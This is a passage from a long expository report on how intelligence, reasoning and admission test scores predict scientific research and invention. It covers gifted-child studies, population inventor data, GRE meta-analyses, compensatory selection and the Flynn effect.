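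Comparing high scorers with other able people avoids some of these problems. Lubinski, Benbow and colleagues, in *Tracking Exceptional Human Capital Over Two Decades*, compared 380 people who had scored in the top 0.01% before age 13 with 586 graduate students at top-ranked American programs in mathematics, engineering and physical science. By their mid-30s the two groups had been about equally successful, for example in winning tenure-track posts at leading universities. The high scorers had been identified without transcripts or references, about ten years younger than the graduate students were when admissions committees used those records to select them.

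Most of these outcomes, however, show whether someone does research, not how good that research is. A person with one minor patent counts the same as someone with forty important ones. Tenure at a leading university is a better sign of quality, but it is rare. In the table, 7.5% of the SMPY participants and 4.3% of the Duke participants had tenure at a research-intensive university.

### Fifteen times as likely, and still unlikely

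At the SMPY rate, 15 of every 100 people who score in the top 1 in 10,000 will have a patent, compared with 1 of every 100 people in general. A high scorer is therefore 15 times as likely as the average person to hold a patent. But 85 of every 100 high scorers don't hold one, so anyone who predicted a patent for each of them would usually be wrong.

The test is even worse at finding inventors. Of the 10,000 patent holders, 9,985 come from outside the high-scoring group, because so few people are in it. In the 1920s the psychologist Lewis Terman selected about 1,500 Californian children for a study of the gifted, mostly by IQ. His team tested and turned down William Shockley and Luis Alvarez, who both later won the Nobel Prize in Physics, and nobody in the selected group ever won one. If outstanding scientists are rare and most people score below the cutoff, we should expect misses like these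 even from a test that predicts fairly well. The story therefore doesn't show that IQ tests are useless, although people sometimes use it to argue that.

How well does a test have to predict to produce a fifteenfold difference? Suppose that scores and a tendency to invent each follow a bell curve, that they are related along a straight line, and that the 1% of people with the strongest tendency get patents. That 1% begins 2.33 standard deviations above the mean. People in the top 1 in 10,000 on the test score about 3.96 standard deviations above the mean on average, so their average tendency to invent is 3.96r, where r is the correlation. They vary around that average with a standard deviation of √(1 − r²). The share of them with a patent is then approximately

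1 − Φ((2.33 − 3.96r) ÷ √(1 − r²))

where Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below x. With no correlation this gives 1%, as it should. A correlation of 0.34 gives 15%, the SMPY figure, and a correlation of 0.26 gives 9%, the Duke figure.

These correlations are no higher than many of the estimates for ordinary jobs. The calculation is rough, and a fairer comparison group would lower them further. Still, it shows that SMPY's figures need not reflect a stronger relation than a validity coefficient of 0.3 does. They look far more impressive because the study compares an extreme group with the average on a rare outcome.

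Studies that calculate correlations directly find weaker relations. In *How Is Intelligence Test Performance Associated with Creative Achievement?* (2021), Maciej Karwowski and colleagues combined 117 correlations from 30 studies and found an average of 0.16 (about 55% on the odds scale used for job performance), with higher correlations for science than for the arts. In many of these studies, people, often students, reported their own accomplishments on questionnaires. Most students have not had time to accomplish much, which probably lowers the correlation. The correlation over a whole career in science may therefore be higher than 0.16, though it is probably lower than 0.34.

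### The threshold claim

Many people think that intelligence matters for science only up to a point, beyond which other qualities matter instead. Stewart-Williams reports in *The IQ Threshold Hypothesis* that this point is usually put at an IQ of 120, which about 9% of people exceed. Lubinski, Webb and colleagues (2001) name Donald MacKinnon, Joseph Renzulli and Howard Gardner among those who have suggested such a threshold.

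The threshold claim is that additional ability stops helping above a certain level, so testing it requires comparing people who are all above the supposed threshold. The claim that scientists need a certain minimum of ability is separate, and it could be true even if additional ability continued to help above the minimum.

Everyone in SMPY is well above an IQ of 120, and Lubinski and Benbow conclude that there is no threshold. They argue that earlier researchers found one because of flaws in study design. To detect the effects of differences within the top 1%, a study needs a test with enough hard questions, such as the SAT for 13-year-olds, and an outcome that is hard to achieve. A college degree is too common, because nearly everyone in the top 1% has one. Studies of rare outcomes also need large samples and decades of follow-up, since people take that long to achieve them. If a researcher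 follows 200 clever people for ten years and three obtain patents, that is too few to show any plausible relation with ability.

Smaller studies could miss an effect because of range restriction, made worse by tests that are too easy. The evidence for an effect is also fairly strong. *Ability Differences Among People Who Have Commensurate Degrees Matter for Scientific Creativity* (Park, Lubinski and Benbow, 2008) reports on 1,586 people from the top 1% in mathematics, followed for more than 25 years and grouped by highest degree. Among those with bachelor's degrees, master's degrees and doctorates alike, the share with at least one patent or scientific publication increased with the mathematics score at age 13.

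The threshold claim has some support for scores on creativity tests, which ask people, for example, to list unusual uses for a brick, but very little for achievements such as patents and papers. In 2013 Emanuel Jauk and colleagues tested 297 people and found thresholds in the relation between IQ and creativity test scores, at IQs from about 85 to 120 depending on how they scored the answers. They found no threshold for actual creative achievement. An earlier meta-analysis by Kyung Hee Kim (2005), with 21 studies and 45,880 people, found an average correlation of only 0.17 between IQ and creativity test scores, and no sign that it was stronger below an IQ of 120 than above it.

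Patent rates climb more steeply at the highest scores, but this doesn't show that ability matters more and more towards the top. The formula above produces a curve of that shape from a single constant correlation. When an outcome requires an extreme value, raising the average a little brings many more people over the threshold if they were already close to it. So we would expect a steeper rise at the top even if each extra point of ability contributed exactly as much as the last.

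### Inventors in whole populations

SMPY can't show how much ability matters compared with family background, because it includes no children of ordinary ability. Economists have studied this question by linking the test scores of whole populations to patent records.

*The Social Origins of Inventors* (2017), by Philippe Aghion, Ufuk Akcigit, Ari Hyytinen and Otto Toivanen, uses test scores from Finnish men entering military service, usually at about 19 or 20. Most Finnish men serve, so the data cover several hundred thousand people across nearly the full range of ability. The tests have verbal, arithmetic and visuospatial parts. The paper's main measure of IQ is the visuospatial part, which resembles Raven's matrices, so this is the closest there is to a large study of abstract puzzles and invention.

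Men with higher visuospatial scores were considerably more likely to become inventors. The relation was stronger for inventors than for doctors or lawyers, two other professions that select for ability. Sons of richer fathers were also more likely to invent, even in a country with cheap education and low inequality. Most of that advantage disappeared once the economists accounted for the parents' education and the son's IQ.

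*Who Becomes an Inventor in America?* (2019), by Alex Bell, Raj Chetty, Xavier Jaravel, Neviana Petkova and John Van Reenen, gives more weight to family. It linked tax records to the patents of 1.2 million inventors. About 8 in 1,000 children from the richest 1% of families became inventors, compared with fewer than 1 in 1,000 from families with below-median incomes. The ratio is again large, but few children in either group became inventors.

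The economists also had third-grade mathematics scores, from about age eight, for children who had attended public schools in New York City. High scorers were much more likely to become inventors, but mainly if their families were well off. To estimate how much of the patenting gap between children from richer and poorer families the scores could explain, the economists gave more weight to high-scoring children from poorer families until both income groups had the same distribution of scores. This shrank the gap by less than a third with third-grade scores and by about half with eighth-grade scores.

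Bell and colleagues take this to mean that poorer children start with much of the ability they need and fall behind during their school years. They may well be right, but measurement error could also explain the increase from a third to a half. A test at age eight is a noisy measure of mathematical ability, so adjusting for its scores removes only part of the difference that ability makes. If older children's scores are more accurate, adjusting for them would close more of the gap even if nobody had fallen behind.

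In both countries, ability and family income reinforced each other. The Finnish economists also found that a higher IQ raised the chance of inventing more among the sons of richer fathers. A test's validity therefore depends on the circumstances of the people who take it. Among children with little chance of a career in invention, even a very good test of inventive ability would barely predict patents, because hardly any of them would get one.

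### Separating ability from its rivals

Test scores at age 13 or 19 could predict patents even if ability isn't the cause. High scorers may go to better schools, have better-educated parents, meet more inventors or be more interested in science. This might not matter to someone who only wants a prediction, but it matters if the scores are used as evidence of research ability, or in a population where schools and families are different.

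Park and colleagues compared people with the same level of degree, which partly addresses the schooling explanation. If high scorers obtained more patents only because they stayed in education longer, scores would not predict patents among people with the same level of degree. This comparison probably understates the relation between scores and patents, because people who earned a doctorate despite a relatively low score are likely to be unusually determined or interested, which should help them later. Lubinski and Benbow add that high scorers keep their advantage after allowing for the caliber of the university. But comparing people by degree level does little to test the interest explanation, because one person with a doctorate may have studied history and another physics, and a physicist is much more likely to patent something.

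The best way to control for family background is to compare brothers. Brothers usually grow up with the same parents, income and neighborhood, so these can't explain why one is more likely to invent than the other. Aghion and colleagues compared brothers close in age and found that IQ still predicted invention. This result is more convincing than it may appear, because test errors make up a larger share of the score difference between brothers than between strangers, which tends to hide a real effect. The comparison still can't separate ability from other differences between brothers, such as their interests.

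Family can also matter in its own right. In a later paper, *Parental Education and Invention*, the Finnish economists compared people whose parents had grown up at different distances from a university. Distance affected whether the parents took a master's degree, but presumably had little direct effect on whether their children became inventors. On that assumption, they found that having a parent with a master's degree considerably raises the chance of becoming an inventor. The assumption is debatable, because towns near universities also have more technology firms and better schools, and many families stay in the same area.

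Bell and colleagues have the best evidence on exposure to inventors. They found that among children whose families moved to areas with many inventors, those who moved at a younger age were more likely to become inventors. Differences between parents could explain this only if the parents more likely to raise inventors also tended to move when their children were younger. The effects are also specific to the type of technology. Among people who now live in Boston, those who grew up in Silicon Valley are especially likely to patent in computing, and those who grew up in Minneapolis, which has many medical device makers, are especially likely to patent medical devices. Girls were more likely to invent in a field if women in their area did so, but the number of male inventors made no difference. Better schools or greater ability are unlikely to produce such a pattern.

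The effect of interests is harder to isolate, because no study has changed people's interests at random or compared people who differ only in their interests. In the second part of their study, Wai and colleagues found that preferences measured at 13, combined with SAT scores, helped predict occupations at 33. Interests therefore provide information that ability scores lack, but we can't tell from this finding how much of the apparent effect of ability is due to interests. Ability and interests probably strengthen each other, since children tend to like what they are good at.

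None of the rival explanations accounts for the whole relation between test scores and achievement. Ability very probably contributes independently, and so do family and exposure. The designs that come closest to isolating ability also give the least information about research quality, because the comparison of brothers measures only whether a man has any patent.

### Whether puzzles add to mathematics scores

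Universities and employers usually know how a candidate has done in mathematics, so a puzzle score is useful to them only if it adds new information.

In the late 1970s, researchers gave spatial tests to 563 SMPY participants who had already taken the SAT. By age 48, 160 of them had produced at least one refereed publication or patent. These people fell into four categories: publications in the arts, humanities, law or social sciences (27 people), publications in biology or medicine (35), publications in other sciences, engineering and mathematics (65), and patents without publications (33). Lubinski and Benbow report that the two SAT scores accounted for 10.5% of the variance between the categories, and that adding spatial scores raised this to 18%. People with only patents had done better on spatial tests than on verbal ones, while those with publications in science and engineering had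 tended to do well on the mathematical, verbal and spatial tests.

This is a substantial addition over 35 years, but the analysis included only the 160 people who had achieved something. The spatial scores helped predict the kind of achievement, and the figures do not show whether the same scores could have distinguished these people from the other 403. The tests also asked the children to fold flat patterns in their heads and reason about mechanical devices, not to find an unstated rule as a matrix puzzle does.

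An older American survey, Project Talent, did include a test of that kind. Its spatial score combined a short test of abstract reasoning about patterns of figures with tests of mechanical reasoning and of folding and rotating shapes. In a sample of about 400,000 high school students, Wai, Lubinski and Benbow reported in 2009 that about 45% of those who later earned doctorates in science, engineering or mathematics had been in the top 4% on this score. Because the result is for the combined score, the pattern test may have contributed a lot or almost nothing. The Finnish study's main results show that a matrix-like test predicts patents when used by itself, but not how much it adds to a prediction based on arithmetic and verbal scores.

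The addition is likely to be small if the different tests predict achievement mainly through the general factor. Suppose that a mathematics test correlates 0.30 with research achievement, a matrix test correlates 0.25 with it, and the two tests correlate 0.60 with each other. (All three figures are invented, but they are plausible.) The square of the best combined correlation is

(0.30² + 0.25² − 2 × 0.30 × 0.25 × 0.60) ÷ (1 − 0.60²) = 0.098

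so the combined correlation is about 0.31. The matrix test predicts achievement almost as well as the mathematics test when each is used alone, but adding it to the mathematics test raises the correlation by only 0.01.

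## Admission tests and the research output of doctoral students

Doctoral students are a more direct case than gifted children because all of them do research, so studies can compare how much each person published, not just who went into science. Many American universities have chosen these students partly by a standardized test, the Graduate Record Examinations (GRE), and kept the scores, which lets researchers check whether high scorers publish more. Several teams found no sign that they do, while a large meta-analysis found a weak relation. Both results can be right, partly because of how committees choose students.

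The GRE's general test has verbal and quantitative parts, and until 2002 it also had an analytical part made up of logic problems. Separate Subject Tests cover what students have learned in a field such as physics or psychology. None of these is an abstract reasoning puzzle, though the general test resembles the mixed batteries that employers use. The Miller Analogies Test, another American admission test, is closer to one. A typical item might be "thermometer is to temperature as barometer is to what?" The solver has to find the relation between the first two words and apply it to the third, much as in a matrix puzzle, but also has to know what a barometer is for.

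### Grades, ratings, papers and citations

*A Comprehensive Meta-Analysis of the Predictive Validity of the Graduate Record Examinations* (Kuncel, Hezlett and Ones, 2001) pooled results on 82,659 students. The table gives the observed correlation between each test and each outcome, with the corrected correlation in parentheses. The numbers of students are for the quantitative part of the exam.

| Outcome | Students | Verbal | Quantitative | Subject Test |
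|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate grades | 14,425 | 0.23 (0.34) | 0.21 (0.32) | 0.31 (0.41) |
| Faculty ratings | 5,112 | 0.23 (0.42) | 0.25 (0.47) | 0.30 (0.50) |
| Completing the degree | 6,304 | 0.14 (0.18) | 0.14 (0.20) | 0.32 (0.39) |
| Publications and conference papers | 3,328 | 0.07 (0.09) | 0.08 (0.11) | 0.17 (0.21) |
| Citations | 2,306 | 0.13 (0.17) | 0.17 (0.23) | 0.20 (0.24) |

All the corrected figures allow for range restriction. Those for grades and ratings also allow for unreliable measurement of the outcome, which raises them slightly relative to the others. Even so, the quantitative part predicts professors' ratings of a student fairly well and the number of papers the student will write very poorly. On the same scale of odds used for jobs, someone in the top half on the test has about a 66% chance of being in the top half for faculty ratings, but only about a 54% chance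 for papers.

GRE scores predict citations better than they predict the number of papers. Kuncel and colleagues had reasons to expect this, since the number of papers depends partly on interest in research and persistence with journals, while citations reflect quality more. The result would be important if it were better supported, but all the citation data and most of the publication data come from a single study of applicants for National Science Foundation fellowships, which Creager published in 1966. The analytical section of the GRE, with its logic problems, was the part of the test most like a puzzle, but the meta-analysis has no figures for how well scores on that section predict papers or citations.

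In 2004 the same three psychologists published a meta-analysis of the Miller Analogies Test. They found that its scores correlate with scores on Raven's matrices and the GRE, and predict graduate school grades, job performance, and other people's ratings of a person's creativity and career potential. This somewhat supports the idea that skill with abstract relations carries over to creative work, but a creativity rating is a less objective measure than published research.

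In the GRE data, Subject Tests were the best predictor of every outcome in the table. Alone, they correlated 0.49 with a combination of grades and faculty ratings, and adding the verbal and quantitative parts of the general test raised this only to 0.52. Kuncel and colleagues suggest that students who already know the field have a head start, and that students who have learned a lot about it are probably the ones who are interested in it. Interest would help explain why Subject Tests predict degree completion so much better than the general test does. Both explanations give reason to doubt that puzzle scores would predict these outcomes as well, because puzzles are designed to exclude learned knowledge and don't measure interest in a field such as biology.

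Small correlations can still be useful to a selective program. Kuncel and colleagues calculate that if a program admits one applicant in ten, a test that correlates 0.10 with success raises the share of admitted students who are above average from 50% to 57%. A later meta-analysis, *The validity of the graduate record examination* (2010), confirmed the results for grades and faculty ratings in nearly 100 studies and found little difference between master's and doctoral students.

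### Two biomedical programs

Two American studies published in January 2017 counted students' papers directly. In one, *The Limitations of the GRE in Predicting Success in Biomedical Graduate School*, Moneta-Koehler, Brown and colleagues (2017) analyzed 495 students who entered Vanderbilt University's biomedical program between 2003 and 2011. The 271 who had finished a PhD and answered an exit survey averaged 1.8 first-author papers, which are usually those on which the student did most of the work. Quantitative, verbal and writing GRE scores had no detectable relation to that number, or to conference presentations or individual grants.

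The same scores did predict grades. Students who scored one standard deviation higher on the quantitative part had first-semester grades that were 0.29 standard deviations higher on average. The difference was 0.16 after controlling for the other test parts, undergraduate grades and some other application information.

Hall, O'Connell and Cook (2017), in *Predictors of Student Productivity in Biomedical Graduate School Applications*, followed all 280 students who entered a similar program at the University of North Carolina (UNC) from 2008 to 2010. By July 2016, 50 of them had at least three first-author papers, 151 had one or two, 41 had papers but none as first author, and 38 had no papers. The four groups had similar test scores and undergraduate grades.

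They had also done similar amounts of research before applying. This is more surprising, because an earlier study of 52 students at the University of California San Francisco had found that previous experience predicted success, though it relied on faculty opinion of who had succeeded. Hall and colleagues counted months of experience, and nearly everyone at UNC had plenty (about 18 months on average), so they couldn't tell how students with none would have done. Counting months also doesn't distinguish time spent designing experiments from time spent washing glassware.

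Interviewers' ratings didn't distinguish the groups either, but letters of recommendation did. Each applicant had three referees, typically former research supervisors, who chose a grade from "exceptional" down to "below average". Students with the best ratings went on to write an average of 1.92 first-author papers, compared with about 1.14 for those with the weakest. Judging by the group averages, the ratings explain roughly 5% of the variance in papers, a correlation a little above 0.2, which is no higher than the corrected figure for Subject Tests. Hall and colleagues examined seven parts of the application, so one was fairly likely to stand out by chance, and the result is only barely significant after a strict correction for this.

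It is still plausible, because the referees had watched the applicant do research, often for a long time. Personnel psychologists would call the work described in a letter a sample of the job, and a test score only a sign of ability.

The results on publications in these studies hardly contradict the meta-analysis, which found an observed correlation of 0.08 between quantitative scores and publications. The p-value that Moneta-Koehler and colleagues report suggests that the correlation at Vanderbilt was about 0.03, either positive or negative, with a margin of error of about 0.12. With 271 students, the study was too small to distinguish a correlation of 0.08 from zero.

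The findings differ mainly on faculty ratings. Vanderbilt mentors rated 210 graduates on ten qualities, and quantitative scores predicted none of the ratings. Verbal scores predicted ratings of how well students handled classwork, kept up with the literature and wrote, but not of their creativity in designing experiments or their overall quality as scientists. In the meta-analysis, the observed correlations between test scores and faculty ratings in the life sciences are a little above 0.2. The Vanderbilt mentors rated only students who had finished, often more than six years after the test, which may explain some of the difference.

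### How a valid test can look useless

Both biomedical studies could include only admitted students. Vanderbilt's admissions committee set no minimum score, but applicants with low scores had to excel elsewhere in their applications. Psychologists call this compensatory selection. Ordinary range restriction makes a correlation smaller, but compensatory selection can erase or even reverse it.

Suppose that 16 people apply to a program. Each has a test score from 1 to 4 and a level of research promise from 1 to 4, which the committee judges from letters, and there is exactly one applicant for every combination. Test scores and promise are therefore unrelated among the applicants. Suppose also that both matter for later research, promise twice as much:

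output = test score + 2 × promise

The committee adds each applicant's score and promise and admits everyone with a total of 6 or more. The six people admitted have (score, promise) pairs of (2, 4), (3, 3), (3, 4), (4, 2), (4, 3) and (4, 4). Among these six, score and promise have a correlation of −0.5.

| Test score | Average output, all applicants | Average output, admitted students |
|---|---|---|
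| 1 | 6 | none admitted |
| 2 | 7 | 10 |
| 3 | 8 | 10 |
| 4 | 9 | 10 |

The test correlates 0.45 with output among all applicants but exactly zero among those admitted, because admitted students with lower scores have enough extra promise to make up for them. Promise still correlates 0.87 with output among admitted students, close to the 0.89 among all applicants. Someone who saw only the admitted students would conclude that the test is useless and the letters are excellent. The results at UNC roughly fit this pattern.

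The usual formula for range restriction can't correct this, because it scales up the observed correlation, which is zero here. Comparing students of equal promise would work. Among the three admitted students with a promise of 4, output rises with test score, from 10 to 11 to 12. But this comparison requires a measure of promise. The Vanderbilt team allowed for undergraduate grades and the selectivity of each student's college, but not for letters or personal statements, and the UNC team looked at each part of the application separately.

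If the best applicant, with a 4 on both, goes to a more famous university, the correlation between test score and output among the remaining five is −0.42, which makes a high score look like a disadvantage. A similar effect could explain an odd finding in *Multi-institutional study of GRE scores as predictors of STEM PhD degree completion*, that men who left doctoral programs in science and engineering had higher scores than men who finished. *Can the GRE predict valued outcomes?*, a reply to studies of this kind, gives the averages as 742 for those who left and 723 for those who finished, out of 800, and objects that the universities involved had almost no students with low scores. It concludes that among students with strong reasoning skills, other factors determine who graduates or does productive research. That conclusion still understates the test's value, because in the example an extra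 point on the test adds as much to an admitted student's output as to anyone else's, even though the correlation doesn't reflect it.

Larger samples don't remove the problem. Weissman (2019), in *Do GRE scores help predict getting a physics Ph.D.?*, calculates that if scores and other qualities are unrelated among applicants, and a committee weighs them equally and admits the top half, the two will correlate −0.47 among those admitted. The same method gives about −0.66 for a committee that admits the top 18%, roughly UNC's offer rate. Real committees are less consistent, and strong applicants tend to be strong in several ways, so the true correlations are probably less negative.

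Kuncel and colleagues thought that compensatory selection had little effect on their own data. If universities differed in how far they let good grades make up for low test scores, the correlation between grades and scores should vary across studies, but it varied little. This evidence is indirect, because the correlation could also be stable if all universities compensated to the same extent. It also doesn't show whether strong recommendation letters made up for low scores.

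### The dispute over physics

The fullest argument about selection concerns a study of whether physics students finish their PhDs, a cruder outcome than what they publish. *Typical physics Ph.D. admissions criteria limit access to underrepresented groups* (Miller, Zwickl and colleagues, 2019) used data on nearly 4,000 students in 27 programs, about one in eight of those who began a physics PhD in the United States between 2000 and 2010. An earlier summary by the team, *Typical physics PhD admissions parameters limit access to underrepresented groups*, reports that undergraduate grades were the only measure significantly related to finishing in every version of the analysis. Scores on the Physics Subject Test and the GRE verbal section were not significantly related to finishing in any version.

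Weissman, a physicist at the University of Illinois, objects that the analysis entered the Physics and quantitative tests separately even though their scores correlate at 0.55. He compares this to predicting people's height from the sizes of their left and right shoes. Each shoe may look insignificant because it adds little to the other, but dropping both would be a mistake. When he combined the two tests using the published figures, their association with finishing the doctorate was about 4.5 times its standard error, far beyond what chance would produce. Among American students, those near the top of the score range had about twice the odds of finishing as those near the bottom, equivalent to, for example, completion rates of 75% and 60%. Undergraduate grades predicted completion slightly less well.

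His other main objection is that Miller's team compared students within tiers of similarly ranked programs. If a student with low scores got into a top program, the committee presumably saw something else in the application, so comparing students within a tier strengthens the negative correlation between scores and other qualifications. But top programs might simply be better at getting students through, and an analysis that ignored rank would then attribute the programs' effect to the test. Weissman thinks the data point to selection by admissions committees instead, though he grants that they aren't conclusive.

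In their response, Miller and colleagues compared students within individual programs, which narrows the comparison further. They also used the Physics test without the quantitative one, and the relation between Physics scores and finishing the program just missed the conventional threshold for significance (p = 0.06). This result only weakly supports the claim that the tests predict nothing. Weissman also objects that they did not report a result for the combined score, and this objection does not depend on the dispute about tiers.

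### Students admitted without regard to their scores

A committee that ignores test scores can't make up for low ones by requiring other strengths. From 2007 to 2011, a separate committee at Vanderbilt ignored scores when it chose students for a program that recruited from underrepresented groups. It relied mainly on letters, personal statements and interviews, and admitted 32 students with scores from the 1st to the 91st percentile. *The GRE over the entire range of scores lacks predictive ability* (Sealy, Saunders and colleagues, 2019) reports on the 28 who earned a PhD. Their median number of first-author papers was two, the same as for 209 students who entered by the usual route in the same years. So this committee chose productive students without using the test.

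Sealy and colleagues also say, incorrectly, that their data rule out even mild relationships between scores and outcomes. In their model, a quantitative score 20 percentile points higher is associated with 15% more first-author papers (95% confidence interval from 5% fewer to 40% more). Over that range, students at the 80th percentile could publish anywhere from 13% fewer papers than students at the 20th to 2.7 times as many. Given the spread of scores and papers, the central estimate is equivalent to a correlation of roughly 0.25, as high as any that the meta-analysis found for papers or citations. With 28 people, even a correlation of 0.35 would not be statistically significant. The estimate for verbal scores was close to zero.

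Weissman cites a clearer example for coursework, a 1993 study of a psychology program that did not use the GRE in admissions. GRE scores there correlated between 0.55 and 0.70 with performance in statistics, assessment and research methods classes, far above the usual correlations with grades. Selecting students by GRE score apparently hides much of the test's relation with coursework, and it may do the same for research.

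Programs that drop the GRE could provide larger samples, but only if their students still take it and someone records the scores without showing them to the admissions committee. A program that stops asking for scores can compare the students it admitted before and after the change. This would test whether the committee chooses well without the GRE, but not whether scores predict research. Weissman proposed a stronger design that would randomly assign volunteer departments to different GRE policies for a year and then switch them.

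Compensatory selection tends to lower correlations, so it doesn't undermine the positive results for grades. It probably doesn't undermine the result for letters either, since UNC's committee also chose students partly by their letters, which should have weakened the relation between letters and papers. But it does undermine the claims that test scores have no bearing on research output or on finishing a physics PhD.

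That doesn't make the test valid. If scores had no bearing on research and selection were as strong as in the example, low scorers would have more promise and should publish slightly more. But letters correlate only about 0.2 with papers, so the expected correlation between scores and papers would be around −0.1, too close to zero for studies of this size to detect reliably. The better evidence against the test comes from Vanderbilt, where the same scores predicted grades but not papers among students chosen by the same committee. Compensatory selection could produce that contrast only if papers depend more than grades do on the qualities the committee weighed against the scores.

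## When human puzzle scores rise through practice or across generations

The studies of employees, inventors and doctoral students compare people tested at roughly the same time. They don't show what happens to research when average scores rise, as they did for most of the twentieth century. Scores also rise when people retake a test or train for it. In all these cases, scores seem to rise considerably more than general ability does.

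### A century of gains

Psychologists call the rise across generations the Flynn effect, after James Flynn, who documented it in the 1980s. In *Solving the IQ Puzzle*, Flynn recalls receiving data on young Dutch men in 1984. The Dutch army had given its recruits the same 40 items from Raven's matrices since 1952, and within thirty years the average had risen by about 20 IQ points (15 points are one standard deviation).

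*One Century of Global IQ Gains* (Pietschnig and Voracek, 2015) pooled 271 samples from 31 countries, with almost four million people. Scores on fluid intelligence tests rose by an average of 0.41 IQ points a year, or about ten points in 25 years, and scores on crystallized intelligence tests rose by 0.21 points a year, or about five in 25 years. Scores rose in poor regions too. *IQ on the Rise* compares children tested in rural Kenya in 1984 and 1998, and the largest gains were again on a fluid intelligence test, Raven's matrices.

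Patent rates among people who were mathematically gifted as children fit a correlation of 0.26 to 0.34 between test scores and a tendency to invent. If the same correlation held over time, the Dutch gain of 20 points would raise the average tendency to invent by 0.35 to 0.45 standard deviations, and the share of people with a patent would rise from 1% to between 2.4% and 3%. In a 1987 paper, Flynn looked for signs of such an increase and found none. Nobody seemed to have noticed that young people were much cleverer than their parents, and the number of Dutch patents had fallen since the 1960s. The patent figures are weak evidence, because from 1978 inventors could apply to the new European Patent Office instead of the national one.

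### Why matrix scores rose most

Over 55 years, American children gained 24 points on Similarities, the part of a standard intelligence test that asks what two things have in common. They gained only about three points each on vocabulary, arithmetic and general information. Flynn estimates that Americans gained roughly five points per decade on Raven's, which would be about 27 points over the same period.

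He explains the pattern by the spread of scientific habits of thought. Asked how dogs and rabbits are alike, a boy in 1900 would have said that people hunt rabbits with dogs, which earns no points, while a boy today says that both are mammals and gets full marks. Similarly, people do better on Raven's matrices if they are used to applying logic to shapes with no practical meaning. The change in habits hardly affected scores on vocabulary and general information tests, because these sample what people need in everyday life.

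Arithmetic is a harder case, because mathematics and matrices both seem to need reasoning. Flynn points out that many American schools have taught children Raven's-type problems since 1991 in the hope of improving their mathematics. He thinks the two skills have little to do with each other, because scores rose a lot on Raven's and hardly at all on arithmetic. That may be too strong, since poorer teaching or less practice could have held arithmetic scores down while reasoning improved. Still, puzzle scores can rise a lot without a similar rise in a skill that many scientists need.

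Fox and Mitchum (2014), in *Confirming the Cognition of Rising Scores*, tested a more detailed version of this explanation with puzzles that ask for the next letter in a series. In *aybycydy*, the *y* never changes, so it is easy to see that the other letters run through the alphabet and that *e* comes next. In *abbacddceff* the answer is also *e*, but the solver has to notice that *a*, *c* and *e* fill the same positions in three groups of letters. They compared two groups of people of the same age, born about 20 years apart. Among people with the same overall ability on the test, those born later did better on the more abstract items.

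Two people from different generations could therefore have the same total score for different reasons. The later-born person might be better at seeing abstract correspondences but worse at another skill the test requires, such as keeping track of several rules at once.

### Whether equal scores mean equal ability

By today's norms, the average American of 1900 would have had an IQ between 50 and 70. Flynn argues that most of them were not intellectually disabled, because they coped well with everyday life. If he is right, a score of 70 meant something different in 1900 than it does now.

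Psychologists test for such changes in meaning by modeling a person's score on each test in a battery as

score = baseline + loading × ability + remainder

The loading is how many points an extra unit of ability adds. The baseline is the expected score of someone whose ability is zero on the chosen scale, and the remainder covers luck and skills specific to this test. The test has measurement invariance across two groups if the baseline and the loading are the same in both. Equally able people in either group then have the same expected score, and a gap between the group averages reflects a gap in ability. If one group has a higher baseline, its members score higher on average than equally able members of the other.

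If only the general factor had risen, scores on each test would have risen in proportion to the test's loading on that factor. The Similarities and general information tests have similar loadings, but Flynn reports that the gain on Similarities was 12 times as large. *To g or Not to g?*, which covers 1,187 American children tested between 1957 and 1999, also found that gains did not follow the loadings closely.

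Abilities other than the general factor may also have changed, so a full test has to allow for changes in several abilities. Wicherts, Dolan and colleagues (2004) did this with five datasets in *Are intelligence tests measurement invariant over time?* Three were Dutch and covered an adult intelligence test given in 1967 and 1999, an aptitude test from 1984 and 1995, and a children's test from 1982 and 1993. The other two came from other researchers' published data. The team fitted the model to the earlier and later groups together, required the baselines and loadings to be equal across groups, and checked whether the model still fitted the scores.

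Some of the tests in each battery had what psychologists call uniform bias, meaning the baseline score had shifted by the same amount at every level of ability. Wicherts and colleagues concluded that changes in the underlying abilities could not explain all of the gains. They did not find bias in every test, so some of the improvement may be real.

If scores rise by five points for everybody born after 1970, nobody's rank within that generation changes, and neither does the test's correlation with grades, patents or anything else in that generation. A psychologist who checked the test's validity every ten years would get the same coefficient each time and could not tell from it that average scores were no longer comparable across generations.

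The Norwegian army has given conscripts an unchanged test of matrices, word similarities and mathematical reasoning since 1954. Nordmo, Norrøne and Lang-Ree (2025), in *Reevaluating the Flynn effect, and the reversal*, found that the rise in total scores up to 1993 came mainly from the matrices. After allowing for skills specific to each part, they could not attribute the rise to the general factor.

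### Falling scores

Since the 1990s, scores have fallen in several countries. *The secular trend of intelligence test scores* cites a review that found declines in seven European countries among people tested between 1975 and 2012. *Flynn effect and its reversal are both environmentally caused* (Bratsberg and Rogeberg, 2018) found that the decline in Norway also appears within families, with younger brothers scoring lower than older ones. This rules out explanations such as immigration or less able parents having more children, because brothers share their parents.

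The fall in Norwegian scores does not necessarily mean that scientific ability has fallen. Nordmo and colleagues found that the fall, like the rise, does not reflect the general factor, and that it came mostly from the word and number tests. *Cognitive Testing Practices for Basic Military Training in the Nordic Countries* mentions two plausible causes, that conscripts now use devices for calculation and that some of the words in the test have gone out of use.

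*Measurement-Invariant Fluid Anti-Flynn Effects in Population—Representative German Student Samples (2012–2022)* (Oberleiter, Patzl and colleagues, 2024) found a fall in fluid reasoning scores that satisfied measurement invariance. This is better evidence of a change in ability than a decline without invariance, though only in the ability this kind of test measures. *Domain-specific patterns of the Flynn effect*, a new meta-analysis from Vienna, covers more than 3,000 score changes up to 2025. It found average changes from a loss of 0.11 points a year to a gain of 0.30, depending on the narrow ability, and notes that a lack of invariance limits what anyone can infer from them.

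### Taking the test again

Practice raises scores much faster than generational change does. In 2007 John Hausknecht and colleagues pooled 50 studies of people who took a cognitive test more than once and found an average gain of about a quarter of a standard deviation, or four IQ points. The gain was larger if people got the same questions again or had coaching in between. A 2018 meta-analysis by Jana Scharfen and colleagues found a gain of a third of a standard deviation on the second attempt. The total gain reached about half a standard deviation by the third attempt and then leveled off.

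Taking a test for an hour doesn't make anyone five IQ points more intelligent, so most of this gain must come from something else. Taylor Hayes, Alexander Petrov and Per Sederberg tracked the eye movements of 35 people who took Raven's advanced matrices twice, and found that people who improved had often changed how they looked at the puzzles, for example by scanning along the rows more systematically. These changes accounted for about a third of the variance in the gains. Once the researchers had allowed for them, the remaining gains were no longer statistically significant, though a study of only 35 people could have missed a real effect.

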